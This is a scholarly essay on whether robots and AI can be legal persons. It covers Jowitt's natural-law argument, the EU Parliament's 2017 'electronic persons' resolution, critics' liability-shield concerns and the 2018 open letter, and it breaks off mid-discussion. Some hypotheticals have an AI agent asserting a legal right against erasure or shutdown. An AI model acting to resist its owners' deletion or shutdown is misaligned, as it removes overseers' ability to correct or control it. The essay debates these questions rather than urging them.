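# Joshua Jowitt and the dispute over legal personhood for robots and AI

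## Legal personhood and the European Parliament's 2017 proposal for "electronic persons"

Legal personhood is the status that allows an entity to hold legal rights, owe legal duties, or both. Humans and companies have it, but in most Western legal systems cars, dogs and computers do not. Legal theorists paid the subject little attention for decades, as Kurki recounts in *Legal Personhood* (2023), and returned to it when campaigners began to claim the status for animals and rivers, and when AI began to look like a candidate. Joshua Jowitt, a legal theorist at Newcastle University, argues that lawmakers would have to recognise some machines as legal persons. Others think that granting machines this status would do harm, or that lawmakers should grant it only where it proves useful.

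The argument moved from journals into politics on 16 February 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider whether the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons". How much the Parliament was asking for depends on the legal meaning of "person", which differs from the ordinary one.

### Persons, things and human beings

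In a 2024 article for Middle Temple, one of London's societies of barristers, Jowitt and the judge Colin Birss describe "legal person" as only a label. An entity with the label can have rights and duties, so courts can recognise it. Anything without the label is a thing, which people can own. Robots are currently things, so a pedestrian injured by one has to sue someone other than the robot.

Being human and being a legal person are different things. Jowitt and Birss give the example of Gwyneth Bebb, who went to court in 1913 to challenge the rule that kept women from practising law. One of the court's reasons for upholding the rule was that a woman's legal personhood merged into her husband's on marriage, so a future husband might be bound by contracts she had made before he met her. The judges knew that Bebb was a human being, and she kept other rights, such as the right not to be the victim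 of a crime. Companies at the time could have a vote cast on their behalf in general elections.

Lawyers call human beings natural persons and call companies, universities and states artificial ones. An artificial person is distinct from the people who set it up and has its own property, contracts and debts. In the Middle Ages, monks could not own property but monasteries needed to, so Pope Innocent IV declared the monastery a fictional person. The word "natural" is slightly misleading, because a human being's legal personhood also depends on law, and legal systems that allowed slavery withheld most of it from slaves.

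Natural persons also differ in their legal personhood. A baby can inherit a house, but a guardian has to manage it, and nobody can hold the baby legally responsible for anything. Kurki calls the baby's status passive legal personhood. A competent adult also has active legal personhood, and so can sign contracts alone and be held responsible for crimes.

### One status, or a bundle of them

Most lawyers would define a legal person using some version of what Kurki calls the Orthodox View, that a legal person is anything that holds rights or duties, or has the capacity to hold them, and that everything else is a thing. Jowitt and Birss trace this division to the Roman jurist Gaius. Kurki thinks this is probably a mistake, because Gaius discussed slaves both as persons and as things. Kurki instead credits Renaissance and later German scholars with making the two categories mutually exclusive.

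In 2014 a New York court refused to extend legal rights to chimpanzees, reasoning that a person has both rights and duties and that a chimpanzee cannot bear duties. Taken strictly, that test would exclude newborn babies. The prevailing view in continental Europe treats personhood as a precondition that an entity must meet before it can acquire any particular right. "Capacity" in this sense is a status that the law confers, and it does not depend on the holder's intelligence.

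Kurki's main objection to the Orthodox View is that it cannot account for intermediate cases. Slaves in the American South could not make enforceable contracts, and lawyers classed them as property, yet courts tried them for crimes and they could appeal against conviction. If holding a single right or duty makes someone a legal person, they were legal persons. Animals would be too if laws against cruelty give them rights, as they do under one respectable theory of rights.

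Kurki therefore proposes that personhood, like ownership, is a bundle. Its items, which can be held separately, include protection of life and liberty, the ability to own property, immunity from being owned, access to the courts, the power to make contracts and liability for wrongs. An adult has all of them, a baby has roughly the first half, and a legislature could give a new entity only two or three. This leaves the boundary of personhood unclear, since no particular number of items makes something a person, and Kurki concedes that the older view is simpler to state. But the theory's practical idea is fairly uncontroversial. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, accepts that different categories of legal person can have "different bundles of rights and obligations", according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*.

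A Virginia law shows how the two views diverge over machines. The state legislature gave small delivery robots on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". The philosopher David Gunkel reads those words literally. If he is right, then on the Orthodox View Virginia already has robot persons. Kurki doubts that the legislature meant to go that far, since the same statute also refers to the rights of bicycles. More likely, it wanted to avoid restating the traffic rules. On the bundle view, the robots are not persons whatever the legislature meant, because a driver who crushed one would presumably have to compensate its owner, and the robot itself would have no claim.

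### Reasons for granting it, and whether they bind

In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) distinguishes instrumental reasons for making an entity a legal person, which concern its usefulness to others, from inherent reasons, which concern what the entity itself is owed. The usual instrumental reasons are accountability and administrative efficiency, while inherent reasons rest on moral worth and autonomy. Companies are the standard instrumental case, because hardly anyone thinks a company deserves legal personhood, only that granting it helps trade. Babies, by contrast, are legal persons whether or not they are useful to others.

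One could argue for a robot's personhood on either ground, and the choice affects which rights and duties the robot would have. A robot that is to pay for the accidents it causes needs money and an address for lawsuits, while one that is owed something for its own sake needs protection from damage and perhaps some say over what happens to it. Chesterman thinks neither kind of reason is yet strong enough to justify personhood for AI.

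Even if an inherent reason were strong enough, it might mean only that lawmakers ought to give a machine a claim in law, not that the machine already had one. Which of these follows depends on a much older dispute between legal positivists and defenders of natural law. Positivists hold that a rule's legal validity depends on its social source, such as a vote in a legislature or a court ruling, and not on its moral merit. Defenders of natural law hold that validity depends in part on moral content.

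Positivists and natural lawyers disagree about *Dred Scott*, the 1857 case in which the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. A positivist can call the rule monstrous and still call it law, because the court with authority over the question laid it down. John Finnis, a natural lawyer whom Kurki quotes at length, thinks the judges erred as judges. He thinks they needed a just account of who is a person before consulting any statute or even the constitution, and should then have read the texts to fit that account as far as possible. The positivist may agree that the judges erred if, for instance, they ignored a commitment to equality in the constitution, but that conclusion might not hold under a different constitution.

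Jowitt works within natural law, which is the minority position today. He therefore disagrees with what he and Birss report as the common understanding among lawyers, that officials have absolute discretion over who or what counts as a person.

### What the Parliament asked for

In its 2017 resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament gave only instrumental reasons, which concerned compensation for people harmed by robots. Under the existing rules, someone injured by a robot could seek compensation from a human (the maker, operator, owner or user) who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. Failing that, the victim could turn to the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, but would have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

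Members feared that neither route would cover harm caused by robots able to learn. For example, a delivery robot might discover after a year on the streets that cutting across a cycle lane saves time, and then knock down a cyclist. The robot may have no manufacturing defect, and perhaps nobody was careless. The Parliament saw a similar difficulty with contracts, where machines had begun to choose counterparties and negotiate terms.

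Members defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take and carry out decisions without outside control. They described this autonomy as "of a purely technological nature" and did not suggest that such a robot has a mind. Their working definition of a smart robot required some physical body, so a program running on a server would seem not to qualify.

Paragraph 59 lists the solutions that the Parliament wanted the Commission to study. Makers or owners of certain robots might have to buy insurance, as car owners do. A compensation fund might cover damage that insurance did not. Makers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund, or who jointly took out insurance, might in return have limited liability. There might be a single fund for all smart robots or one for each category, with contributions due once or at intervals. Each robot might also carry a registration number that would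 let anyone dealing with it find out who contributed to the fund and the limits of the fund's liability.

The proposal for electronic persons comes last, in paragraph 59(f). Members asked the Commission to study a separate legal status for robots, to be created "in the long run", under which the most advanced autonomous machines, if no others, could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". They also suggested "possibly applying electronic personality" where robots make their own decisions or deal independently with third parties.

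This is a minimal form of legal personhood, since the only part of the bundle of rights and duties that the Parliament named is the duty to pay compensation. But as Kurki points out, an AI system that owes compensation must also be able to own property, so at least one right must accompany the duty. Paragraph 59(f) is also closer to the more modest options listed above it than the phrase "electronic person" suggests. A registered robot with its own fund and a published limit on liability already looks much like a small limited company.

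### How the wording softened

Mady Delvaux, the member in charge of the file, wrote a bolder first version, the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, dated 31 May 2016. In its recitals, the opening statements of reasons, Delvaux stated that robots' growing autonomy "makes the ordinary rules on liability insufficient". She wrote that new rules should settle how a machine could be held responsible, "partly or entirely", for what it did, and that it was becoming "more and more urgent" to decide whether robots should have a legal status. In the adopted recital, members only question whether the ordinary rules are sufficient, and any new rules would clarify the liability "of various actors". The adopted recital omits the claim of urgency and the question of legal status in that form.

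The next recital changed in the same direction. Delvaux had asked whether robots were natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or whether they needed a new category with its own rights and duties. The adopted text keeps the possible new category but drops the list and the mention of rights and duties. In the paragraph on electronic persons, Delvaux's draft had given them "specific rights and obligations". The final version keeps only the responsibility for damage and adds the phrases "in the long run" and "possibly".

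Delvaux wanted the compensation fund both to guarantee compensation and to hold investments, donations and payments made to robots for their services. The second purpose was deleted, but the words "not only" remained before the first in the adopted 59(b), leaving the sentence incomplete.

The most substantial change to the draft was outside the recitals. Delvaux had proposed that the more autonomous a robot was, the lower other parties' responsibility should be. The European Parliament adopted something close to the reverse, that greater autonomy and longer training should increase the responsibility of the robot's trainer. It added that, for now, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot", which counts against reading 59(f) as a plan to release people from responsibility.

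The Legal Affairs Committee softened the proposal before it reached the full Parliament. The recitals and paragraph 59(f) already have their final wording in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee issued on 27 January. Three weeks later, the full Parliament removed passages on a robot tax, a basic income and collective claims by consumers, but it left the electronic person unchanged, even though the idea had been dismissed in a study for the same committee as "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate", as Out-Law's *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws* reported.

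### A request, not a law

The resolution did not create electronic persons or require anyone to create them. Parliament adopted it under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets Parliament ask the Commission for a legislative proposal. Lawyers at the firm Dentons explained at the time that the Commission could draft a directive or decline, but had to give reasons if it declined.

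The Parliament asked for less on electronic persons than the resolution's reputation suggests. It wanted a directive that followed the recommendations in an annex, which contains a register of robots, compulsory insurance and a back-up fund. Electronic persons appear only in paragraph 59, among the options that the Commission was to "explore, analyse and consider" when it assessed the impact of whatever it proposed.

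Jowitt (2026), in *A constitutivist account of legal personality*, argues that agency is enough for legal personhood in any legal system that makes personhood a condition of having rights. Jowitt defines an agent as a being that can choose to act for an end it desires. On this view, if a machine is an agent, legislators in such a system must recognise it as a legal person, whether or not doing so is useful. Opponents of electronic personhood include the signatories of the open letter for which Nevejans (2018) sought support in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*. Some opponents fear that people would use the status to escape responsibility for harm they had caused. Those who make the pragmatic case would grant AI some of the rights and duties of legal personhood wherever that serves people, whatever the machine's moral status.

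## Jowitt's view: a machine that is an agent must be a legal person

In his 2023 book, *Agency, Morality and Law*, Jowitt defends a strong version of natural law, on which a rule must be morally permissible to be valid law. The book won the European Award for Legal Theory, and Jowitt is now extending its argument to legal personhood in a second book, according to the Bonavero Institute of Human Rights' *A constitutivist account of legal personhood and nonhuman rights*.

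In *The Desirability of Legal Rights for Novel Beings*, Jowitt (2021) first asks what entitles people to claim rights for themselves, and then who else has the same entitlement. People who argue about rights for machines often start instead by asking whether the machine is conscious or can suffer. Jowitt takes his answer, agency, from the American moral philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004), who taught at the University of Chicago and published *Reason and Morality* in 1978.

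### Gewirth's argument, step by step

Gewirth concludes that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all agents, on pain of contradicting itself. He calls this the Principle of Generic Consistency. He does not start from a moral premise, because someone who rejects morality could simply refuse it. He starts from what any agent must accept about itself, which is why the argument runs in the first person. Capps and Pattinson, in *The Past, Present and Future of Ethical Rationalism*, set it out in eleven steps, which condense to seven:

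1. I act for a purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I find it worth pursuing.
3. Whatever my purpose is, I need freedom and well-being in order to act for it, so I must value these too.
4. I therefore ought to defend my freedom and well-being, unless I am willing to accept damage to my ability to act.
5. Other agents therefore ought not to take them from me against my will, and ought to help me when I cannot secure them alone. In other words, I have a right to them.
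6. I have this right because I am an agent.
7. Every other agent therefore has the same right, and I must respect it.

"Freedom and well-being" means whatever an agent needs to act at all, such as life and mental equilibrium, or to act successfully, such as accurate information. These needs vary by agent. Deryck Beyleveld, the main defender of Gewirth's argument, points out that humans need air of a certain composition, but agents with a different make-up might not. A machine agent might instead need electricity and an intact memory.

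Step 6 extends the argument to machines. If an agent says she has the right because she is human, she must accept that she would not have it if she were not human. But the first five steps, which relied only on the fact that she acts for purposes, already committed her to claiming the right. She therefore contradicts herself if she bases the claim on anything narrower than agency, such as being human, being alive or being made of flesh.

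The principle would also give a machine agent duties. *Safety without alignment* (2023) points out that if Gewirth is right, his principle binds an artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a human's) just as it binds people.

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) translates the reasoning into a formal language so that a computer can check it. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) reports that automated provers helped to find and repair some minor faults. The conclusion therefore follows from the premises as formalised. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether those premises are true of real agents, which a prover cannot test.

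### From a moral right to a legal one

A legal positivist could accept all seven steps and still say that the law may treat a machine agent as property. Jowitt (2020) answers in *Legal rights for animals* that law exists to guide action, so a legal rule has to give people a reason to act. Gewirth's principle, if sound, limits every reason an agent can have. A rule that contradicts the principle therefore gives nobody a reason to comply, and Jowitt concludes that it is not valid law.

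He applied this to machines in *Assessing Contemporary Legislative Proposals for their compatibility with a natural law case*, an article published in the journal *AI & Society* online in April 2020 and in print the following year. Jowitt (2021) argues that if a legal system lets only persons enforce rights, it must grant personhood to every agent, and a rule that excludes an agent is invalid. For example, a machine that is beyond doubt an agent might ask a court to stop its owner from erasing it, under a statute that says no machine can be a legal person. A positivist judge would dismiss the claim, perhaps while condemning the statute. On Jowitt's view, the judge should hold that the statute has no force against this claimant.

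Positivists will probably resist the move from "gives no reason to obey" to "is not law". One can describe what a legal system requires without endorsing it, just as one can explain the rules of a game one thinks silly. Beyleveld concedes that people may speak of legal obligations in this detached way. But he replies that if Gewirth's principle binds everyone, there is no point in calling something an obligation when no agent ought to accept it. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "valid" and partly about what the judge should do, which depends mostly on whether Gewirth's argument works.

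Jowitt calls agency a "sufficient, though not necessary" criterion for legal personhood. In his view, an agent needs no further qualification, such as a human body, good character or usefulness to others, and the law may also make persons of things that are not agents, as it does with companies. He defends this position against Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's definition of legal personhood, which he considers narrower.

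Jowitt's claim applies only where a rights holder must be a legal person, so a legislature could in principle satisfy it by letting things hold rights. This might make little difference in practice, because an agent's right to freedom presumably includes a right not to be owned, which is already in Kurki's bundle.

### How the claim changed between 2020 and 2026

In *The Desirability of Legal Rights for Novel Beings*, published in June 2021, Jowitt makes a weaker claim. He argues that it is "at least morally desirable" for a legal system to grant personhood to new kinds of being, biological or not, if they are agents and need the status to hold rights. The words "at least" suggest that he still held the stronger view but was making a claim that more readers could accept. Someone who follows Gewirth but rejects natural law can agree that lawmakers ought to recognise a machine agent, while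 denying that a statute to the contrary is void. The 2023 book returns to the stronger claim that a law must comply with Gewirth's principle to be valid.

In a chapter on animals, *Bridging the gap between jurisprudence and questions of legal status*, Jowitt (2025) again questions officials' absolute discretion over legal status, but bases his alternative on the Radbruch formula. Gustav Radbruch, a German jurist writing just after the Nazi period, held that an unjust statute usually remains law, but loses this status if the injustice is intolerable or its makers deliberately betrayed equality.

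Radbruch's formula is easier for practising lawyers to accept than Gewirth's argument, and German courts have relied on it. But it invalidates only extremely unjust laws, whereas the 2020 argument invalidates any rule that contradicts Gewirth's principle. Under the formula, a statute that left an undoubted agent as someone's property would probably be invalid, but one that made the agent a person with weaker protection than humans have might still be valid.

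In his constitutivist account of April 2026, Jowitt sorts legal persons into two tiers. Core legal persons are moral patients, meaning beings to whom others owe something for their own sake, and legislators have a positive obligation to recognise them. Penumbral legal persons are not moral patients, and officials may choose whether to recognise them. Jowitt accepts that this makes legal personality partly "mind-independent", because a core person's claim to the status does not depend on what any official believes.

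### Who belongs in which tier

Jowitt himself puts an ordinary adult in the core, because he treats agency as the source of humans' claims to rights. He would put a future AI agent there too, because he thinks a legal system must recognise all agents "regardless of their origins". The placements of companies, rivers and present-day AI are inferred from his definitions.

A company is most likely penumbral. The people who run it make its choices, so a legislature that abolished a type of company might wrong its shareholders and staff but would not wrong the company. Companies are a harder case if, as some philosophers think, groups can be agents in their own right. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, in a statute that Jowitt cites and that settled long-standing Māori claims. Repealing it might well wrong the people with whom New Zealand made the settlement, but on Jowitt's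 definitions it would not wrong the river, because a river makes no choices.

Today's AI systems would also be penumbral at most, if they are not agents. On whether they are, Jowitt has said little more than that he agrees with Birss, in Middle Templar's *Can a machine be a person* (2024), that DABUS, an AI system whose creator wanted it recognised as an inventor, is not "there yet". If the same is true of AI in general, the electronic persons of the 2017 resolution would have been penumbral too, and the European Commission was free to refuse them without wronging any robot.

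Babies are a harder case because a newborn does not yet choose ends. If only agents are moral patients, babies fall in the penumbra and a legislature could withdraw their personhood whenever it liked, which almost nobody would accept. Gewirth tried to avoid this result by giving young children and animals rights in proportion to how close they are to being agents. Capps and Pattinson think this fails, partly because the holder of these rights must be able to waive them, and only an agent can waive anything. They argue instead that agents owe some protection to a being that looks like a partial agent, because nobody can be sure it is not a full one. Whether that is enough to put such a being in the core depends on how widely the constitutivist defines the class of moral patients.

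### Does needing something give a right to it?

The standard objection to Gewirth concerns the claim to rights in step 5 and what follows from it. Needing something does not usually give anyone a right to it. For example, a chess player who needs her opponent to blunder has no right to a blunder.

Beyleveld illustrates the objection with two agents, Agnes and Brian. Agnes needs her freedom, so she has a reason to want Brian to leave her alone, and Brian has the same kind of reason to want the same from her. But his need gives her no reason to leave him alone, unless she happens to need him to be free. She could defend her own freedom, admit that Brian has just as much reason to defend his, and take it from him anyway. Bernard Williams made an influential version of this objection, and Kai Nielsen accused Gewirth of confusing what an agent must want with what others ought to do.

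In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Beyleveld agrees that nobody can derive Brian's right from Agnes's need, and denies that Gewirth tried. Agnes's needs determine only what she claims a right to. She must claim a right at all because of a rule she has to accept if she understands what being an agent is: anyone who wants an end must pursue the necessary means or give up the end. The rule applies to her because she is an agent, not because of anything peculiar to her. Her claim therefore rests on her agency, and since Brian is an agent too, she has to grant him the same claim.

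This answers the simple version of the objection. A more careful sceptic will say that Agnes reasons as Agnes, the one agent whose purposes she necessarily cares about, and not as a member of the class of agents. Beyleveld replies that she cannot understand herself as this particular agent without understanding herself as an agent. That seems true, but it does not obviously follow that she has the claim because she is an agent. Kenneth Westphal, who shares Gewirth's aims, has a related doubt. He accepts that each agent must make the claim for itself, but does not think that this alone obliges agents to honour each other's claims.

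David Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent. If being an agent requires respecting others, perhaps one could do without being an agent. Beyleveld replies that a person who asks this already credits herself with motives for acting, and she cannot coherently do that while implying that she is not an agent.

Beyleveld also has a shorter argument for readers who find the full one too ambitious. Anyone who believes that all agents deserve equal concern and respect can get to Gewirth's principle from the first four steps alone. Supporters of human rights seem to believe something similar, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights describes all human beings as equal in dignity and rights. But the shorter argument is not much help with machines, because a person can believe that all human beings are equal without believing the same of all agents. To include machines, Jowitt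 needs either the full argument, including step 6, or an opponent who already believes in equality among agents of every kind.

### How could anyone tell that a machine chooses?

Even if Gewirth is right, someone has to find out which machines are agents. Jowitt's threshold is the ability to choose to act for a desired end. He calls this noumenal or bare agency, after Kant, because it is all that remains of an agent without its particular traits. Acting only on reflex or natural impulse does not count. The threshold is low in one respect, because a clever, ruthless machine could meet it and count as a person for Jowitt. The same machine could fail the test in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), which suggests that an AI might need reasoning ability, autonomy, a lasting identity and perhaps consciousness to be a natural person in law, together with a firm inclination to act morally and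 the ability to keep promises.

How easily a machine can qualify as an agent on Jowitt's view depends on what "choose" and "desire" mean. On a weaker reading, a system desires an end if something inside it directs it towards that end, and it chooses if it selects among options. A chess program does both. On a stronger reading, the end has to matter to the system itself. Jowitt adopts what he calls the standard view of agency without arguing for it. Beyleveld's conception is of the stronger kind, since he thinks agency presupposes capacities for feeling, imagining, valuing and believing, as well as needs and vulnerabilities.

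An AI agent in 2026 can take an instruction to repair a program, plan the work, try something else when a test fails, and keep going until the program runs. On the thin reading it may already qualify as an agent, though so would a lot of older software. The thick reading leaves the question open, because a system to which nothing matters could behave the same way. Brensing (2026), in *Legal Personhood as Functional Instrument*, describes AI systems that are autonomous and goal-directed "without recognized consciousness". According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), moral agency is a matter of internal motivations. An observer of the finished repair does not see those motivations.

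A machine may have chosen its goal even if a user set it, since employees also work towards goals that other people set. But an employee usually took the job for reasons of her own, such as the wages, and it is unclear whether an AI agent has any ends of its own that give it a reason to pursue the assigned goal. A refusal to do the work would not settle the question, because developers train models to refuse certain requests.

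Behaviour is also weaker evidence of agency in these machines than in animals. When a chimpanzee hides food from a rival and comes back for it later, the most likely explanation is that it wanted the food and had a plan, because its brain is similar to a human one and it can't have learned the behaviour from human writing. A language model has learned from a vast amount of writing by and about people who want things and plan to get them, so it would probably talk and act rather like a being with desires whether or not it had any.

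Gewirth's followers, thinking of living beings, developed a way of dealing with uncertainty about other minds. Agnes cannot be certain that Brian is an agent either. Beyleveld argues that she must treat him as one if he behaves like one, because mistaking an agent for a thing would violate his rights, while the opposite mistake would violate nobody's. Taken at face value, this argument means that once an AI system behaved enough like an agent, people would have to respect its rights without first settling whether it really chooses.

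It is hard to say how much likeness is enough. A program that plans well but shows no sign of needs or feelings resembles an agent only in part, and Capps and Pattinson would give an apparently partial agent protection but not the full set of rights. The second mistake can also do harm. If a hospital may not switch off a faulty AI system in case it is an agent, the harm falls on patients, whose agency nobody doubts. Capps and Pattinson would let the hospital weigh which harm is more probable when its duties conflict. But the hospital would then need to estimate how likely the system is to be an agent, and there is no agreed way to do that.

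*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* would leave the criteria, the measurable signs and the procedure to lawmakers, advised by scientists and ethicists. Jowitt could accept the lawmakers' test as a way to find out whether a machine chooses its own ends, but not as what makes it a legal person. In his view, a machine that chooses its own ends would be a core legal person even if it failed the test.

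## The opponents: Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, the 2018 open letter, and Jowitt's reply

Whereas Jowitt starts from what an agent can claim, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant start from the purpose of a legal system. In an article published in September 2017, seven months after the European Parliament's resolution, they recommended that purely synthetic beings should never become legal persons. They accept that lawmakers could make a robot a legal person if they chose, but they object that nobody owes robots the status and that granting it would leave the people whom robots harm worse off.

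### A useful fiction

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant treat legal personhood as a fiction with real effects. A judge can call a company a person without being mistaken about what companies are, because she is using the fiction to let the company make contracts and oblige it to keep them. On their view, whether a robot is a legal person depends entirely on what lawmakers and courts have decided, not on anything about the robot itself.

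Lawmakers can also assign the rights and duties separately. When the United Nations asked in the late 1940s whether it could bring a claim against a state, the International Court of Justice advised that it could. The court reasoned that the UN was an international person, though not a state, and that its rights depended on its purposes. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant want any legislature that creates robot persons to be as specific, and to list each right and duty. Otherwise courts would have to guess which ones came with the new status.

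Even a carefully drafted right or duty may have little effect in practice. Nature has rights under Ecuador's constitution but cannot go to court, so the constitution lets anyone in the country sue on its behalf. In 2011 some Ecuadorians used this power to stop a road expansion that was damaging a watershed. Duties can be just as hard to enforce. The UN won the right to sue more than half a century before anyone confirmed that it was responsible for its own breaches, and there is still no reliable way to sue an international organisation.

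Jowitt can accept most of this for companies and rivers, whose personhood his two-tier account leaves to lawmakers' discretion. But he thinks Bryson, Diamantis and Grant define a legal person too narrowly. They borrow a test that requires a legal person to be able to know and exercise its rights, and to be subject to the sanctions that courts ordinarily apply to humans.

Like the test in the New York chimpanzee case, this one would exclude newborn babies. Jowitt made the same objection in *The legal question of who is a person approaches reckoning* (2022), when New York judges refused to free Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, partly because she could not bear duties. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant could answer that personhood comes in parts and that a baby has some of them. But then a machine's inability to bear duties is a reason not to give it duties, but no longer obviously a reason to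 refuse it rights.

### Whom the law is for

If lawmakers should create persons only when it is useful, someone has to say what it should be useful for. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant name three purposes of a legal system:

1. to further the material interests of the legal persons it recognises;
2. to enforce moral rights and duties that are weighty enough;
3. to prefer human beings when their moral rights conflict with equally weighty rights of some other kind of being.

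They admit that the third is speciesism, but hope that readers will find so small a preference uncontroversial.

The second purpose gives robots a possible route to personhood. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant say that if robots had moral rights, giving them some legal rights would serve the purposes of the law. But they doubt that this will happen. There is no agreement on what gives a being moral rights, and they thought that the robots of 2017 would fail any plausible test. People can also choose not to build robots that would pass. Even a robot with moral rights would not automatically get legal ones, because lawmakers would first have to check for conflicts with the rights of existing persons.

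Jowitt thinks lawmakers have no such choice about an agent. He rejected a similar appeal to consequences in Happy's case, where the court feared that freeing one elephant would bring a flood of claims for other animals. Jowitt called this a pragmatic reason, not a moral one, since a right to liberty is supposed to protect individuals from the majority. That is a good answer when only convenience is at stake, but a less good one when somebody else's moral right is at stake too, such as an injured pedestrian's claim to compensation. Those conflicts worry Bryson, Diamantis and Grant most.

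Jowitt also rejects the preference for humans. In *'Machines Like Me' and the thorny issue of robot rights* (2019), a piece about Ian McEwan's novel, he wrote that robots which are agents would be "equal parties in any rights dispute", although they could lose one. Suppose a firefighter can save either a man or a robot agent, and each would lose everything if not saved. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant would have the law favour the man, but on Jowitt's view the law could not favour him just because he is human.

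In the same piece, Jowitt says it is circular to argue that humans have rights because they are human, and compares this to saying that women cannot vote because they are women. This criticism does not quite fit the 2017 argument. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant allow that a robot might have moral rights as weighty as a human's, but favour the human anyway because, they argue, people made the legal system to serve people. Their argument is partial rather than circular, but it still needs defending, since a parliament of men could once have defended laws that favoured men in the same way.

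### Liability shields

Most of the 2017 article's practical case concerns accountability. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant fear that people would use robot persons as liability shields, which take the blame for harm their users caused. Courts can "pierce the veil" of an artificial person and hold the people behind it responsible, but they do so rarely and unpredictably.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant draw their main warning from the International Tin Council, an organisation through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors could not sue it in the English courts, so they pursued the member states. In October 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected their claim. The creditors had contracted with the Council, a separate legal person, and the judges found no rule in English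 or international law that made its members liable for its debts.

Earlier cases gave the judges little help because the Council was such an unusual entity. In 1926 an arbitral tribunal could look past the Cayuga tribe's legal status to its members, but only because the treaty governing the tribunal let it apply general principles of fairness. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant conclude that anyone creating a new kind of legal person has to provide in advance a way to reach the people behind it.

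An electronic person could do the same thing on a small scale. In an invented example, a delivery company sets up a robot as a legal person and gives it 50,000 euros. The robot hits a cyclist and causes 200,000 euros of damage. If only the robot is liable, the cyclist collects 50,000 euros and bears the other 150,000 herself. If the company were liable instead, it would pay the full 200,000, so the robot's status saves the company 150,000 euros at the cyclist's expense.

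The company would also have less reason to prevent the accident. Suppose a sensor costing 80,000 euros would have prevented it. A company that had to pay 200,000 for the accident would save money by buying the sensor, but one that could lose only 50,000 would save money by letting the accident happen. It could lose even less by withdrawing the robot's earnings every month, so that the account was nearly empty when the cyclist sued.

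All this assumes that the cyclist could have won against the company under the ordinary rules. The Parliament was worried about accidents where she could not. In those accidents, the robot's 50,000 euros is better than nothing. An electronic person works as a shield only if its liability replaces someone else's, and paragraph 59(f) of the resolution did not specify whether it would.

Companies do try to blame their machines. A customer in British Columbia brought a claim against Air Canada for negligent misstatement after relying on advice from its chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot had exercised its own agency. Jowitt and Birss recount in Middle Templar that this argument failed in 2024 because the chatbot was not a legal person and so could not be liable in the airline's place. Air Canada would have had a much better argument if the law had made chatbots liable for their own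 mistakes.

Jowitt's view does not require releasing the airline or the delivery company from liability. An employee is a person, and her employer often still has to pay for harm she causes at work. A legislature could likewise recognise a robot agent as a person and keep the company liable, so the cyclist would collect 50,000 euros from the robot and 150,000 from the company. Shielding the company would take a separate decision to release it from liability.

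### Robots that nobody can hold to account

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant imagine a robot that runs without any human directing it, so piercing the veil would reach nobody. It is unclear who would represent this robot in court, or how it would come to own anything. They think the measures that can still be used against a human who cannot pay, such as a required apology or prison, would be unavailable or pointless against a robot. They leave open the possibility that very careful planning might find a solution.

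Bryson was less open to it in her 2018 blog post *How do we hold AI itself accountable?*, where she wrote that there was no way to make an AI system accountable. She thinks the law works mainly by deterring people from doing wrong, and that compensation matters less. A programmer can easily write an instruction to stay out of jail, but cannot give a machine a human's dread of losing status and years of a short life. Human justice, she writes, is for "societies of organisms like ourselves". She would fine or imprison whoever chose to let the system run on its own. She would also require developers to document how they built it and to log what it perceived and decided, so that courts had evidence.

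This is harder for Jowitt to answer. If a robot agent has a right to freedom, it may leave the delivery company and work for itself, and then there is no employer to pay the missing 150,000 euros. The cyclist would be in much the same position as someone injured by a human with few savings, except that courts can deal with the human in other ways.

Whether they would have other ways of dealing with the robot depends on what counts as an agent. If an agent must have ends that matter to it, as Beyleveld thinks, then the robot has something to lose, and the threat of that loss could influence what it does. Bryson's argument is strongest against machines that want nothing, and on this reading Jowitt does not ask anyone to recognise such machines as legal persons. But if a machine can be an agent merely by selecting among options in pursuit of a goal, he would have to recognise some machines that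 no court could deter. A machine that could restore itself from a copy might be hard to deter on either reading.

### The 2018 open letter

According to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), Nathalie Nevejans wrote the open letter in March 2018, while the European Commission was drafting its first policy paper on AI and robotics. Nevejans taught law at the University of Artois and sat on the ethics committee of the French National Centre for Scientific Research. The signatories included AI and robotics experts, industry leaders, lawyers, ethicists and health professionals. The letter had more than 150 signatories when Cuddy reported on it for Euronews on 13 April 2018, in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, and 257 by 8 June.

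The signatories' technical objection was that the Parliament had justified electronic persons by falsely claiming that nobody could prove liability for the damage robots cause. In the English text printed in UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, they blame this claim on an overestimate of what advanced robots could do, a superficial understanding of how robots learn, and a picture of robots "distorted by science fiction". They attacked a stronger claim than the Parliament had made, since the adopted resolution only questions whether the ordinary rules are sufficient.

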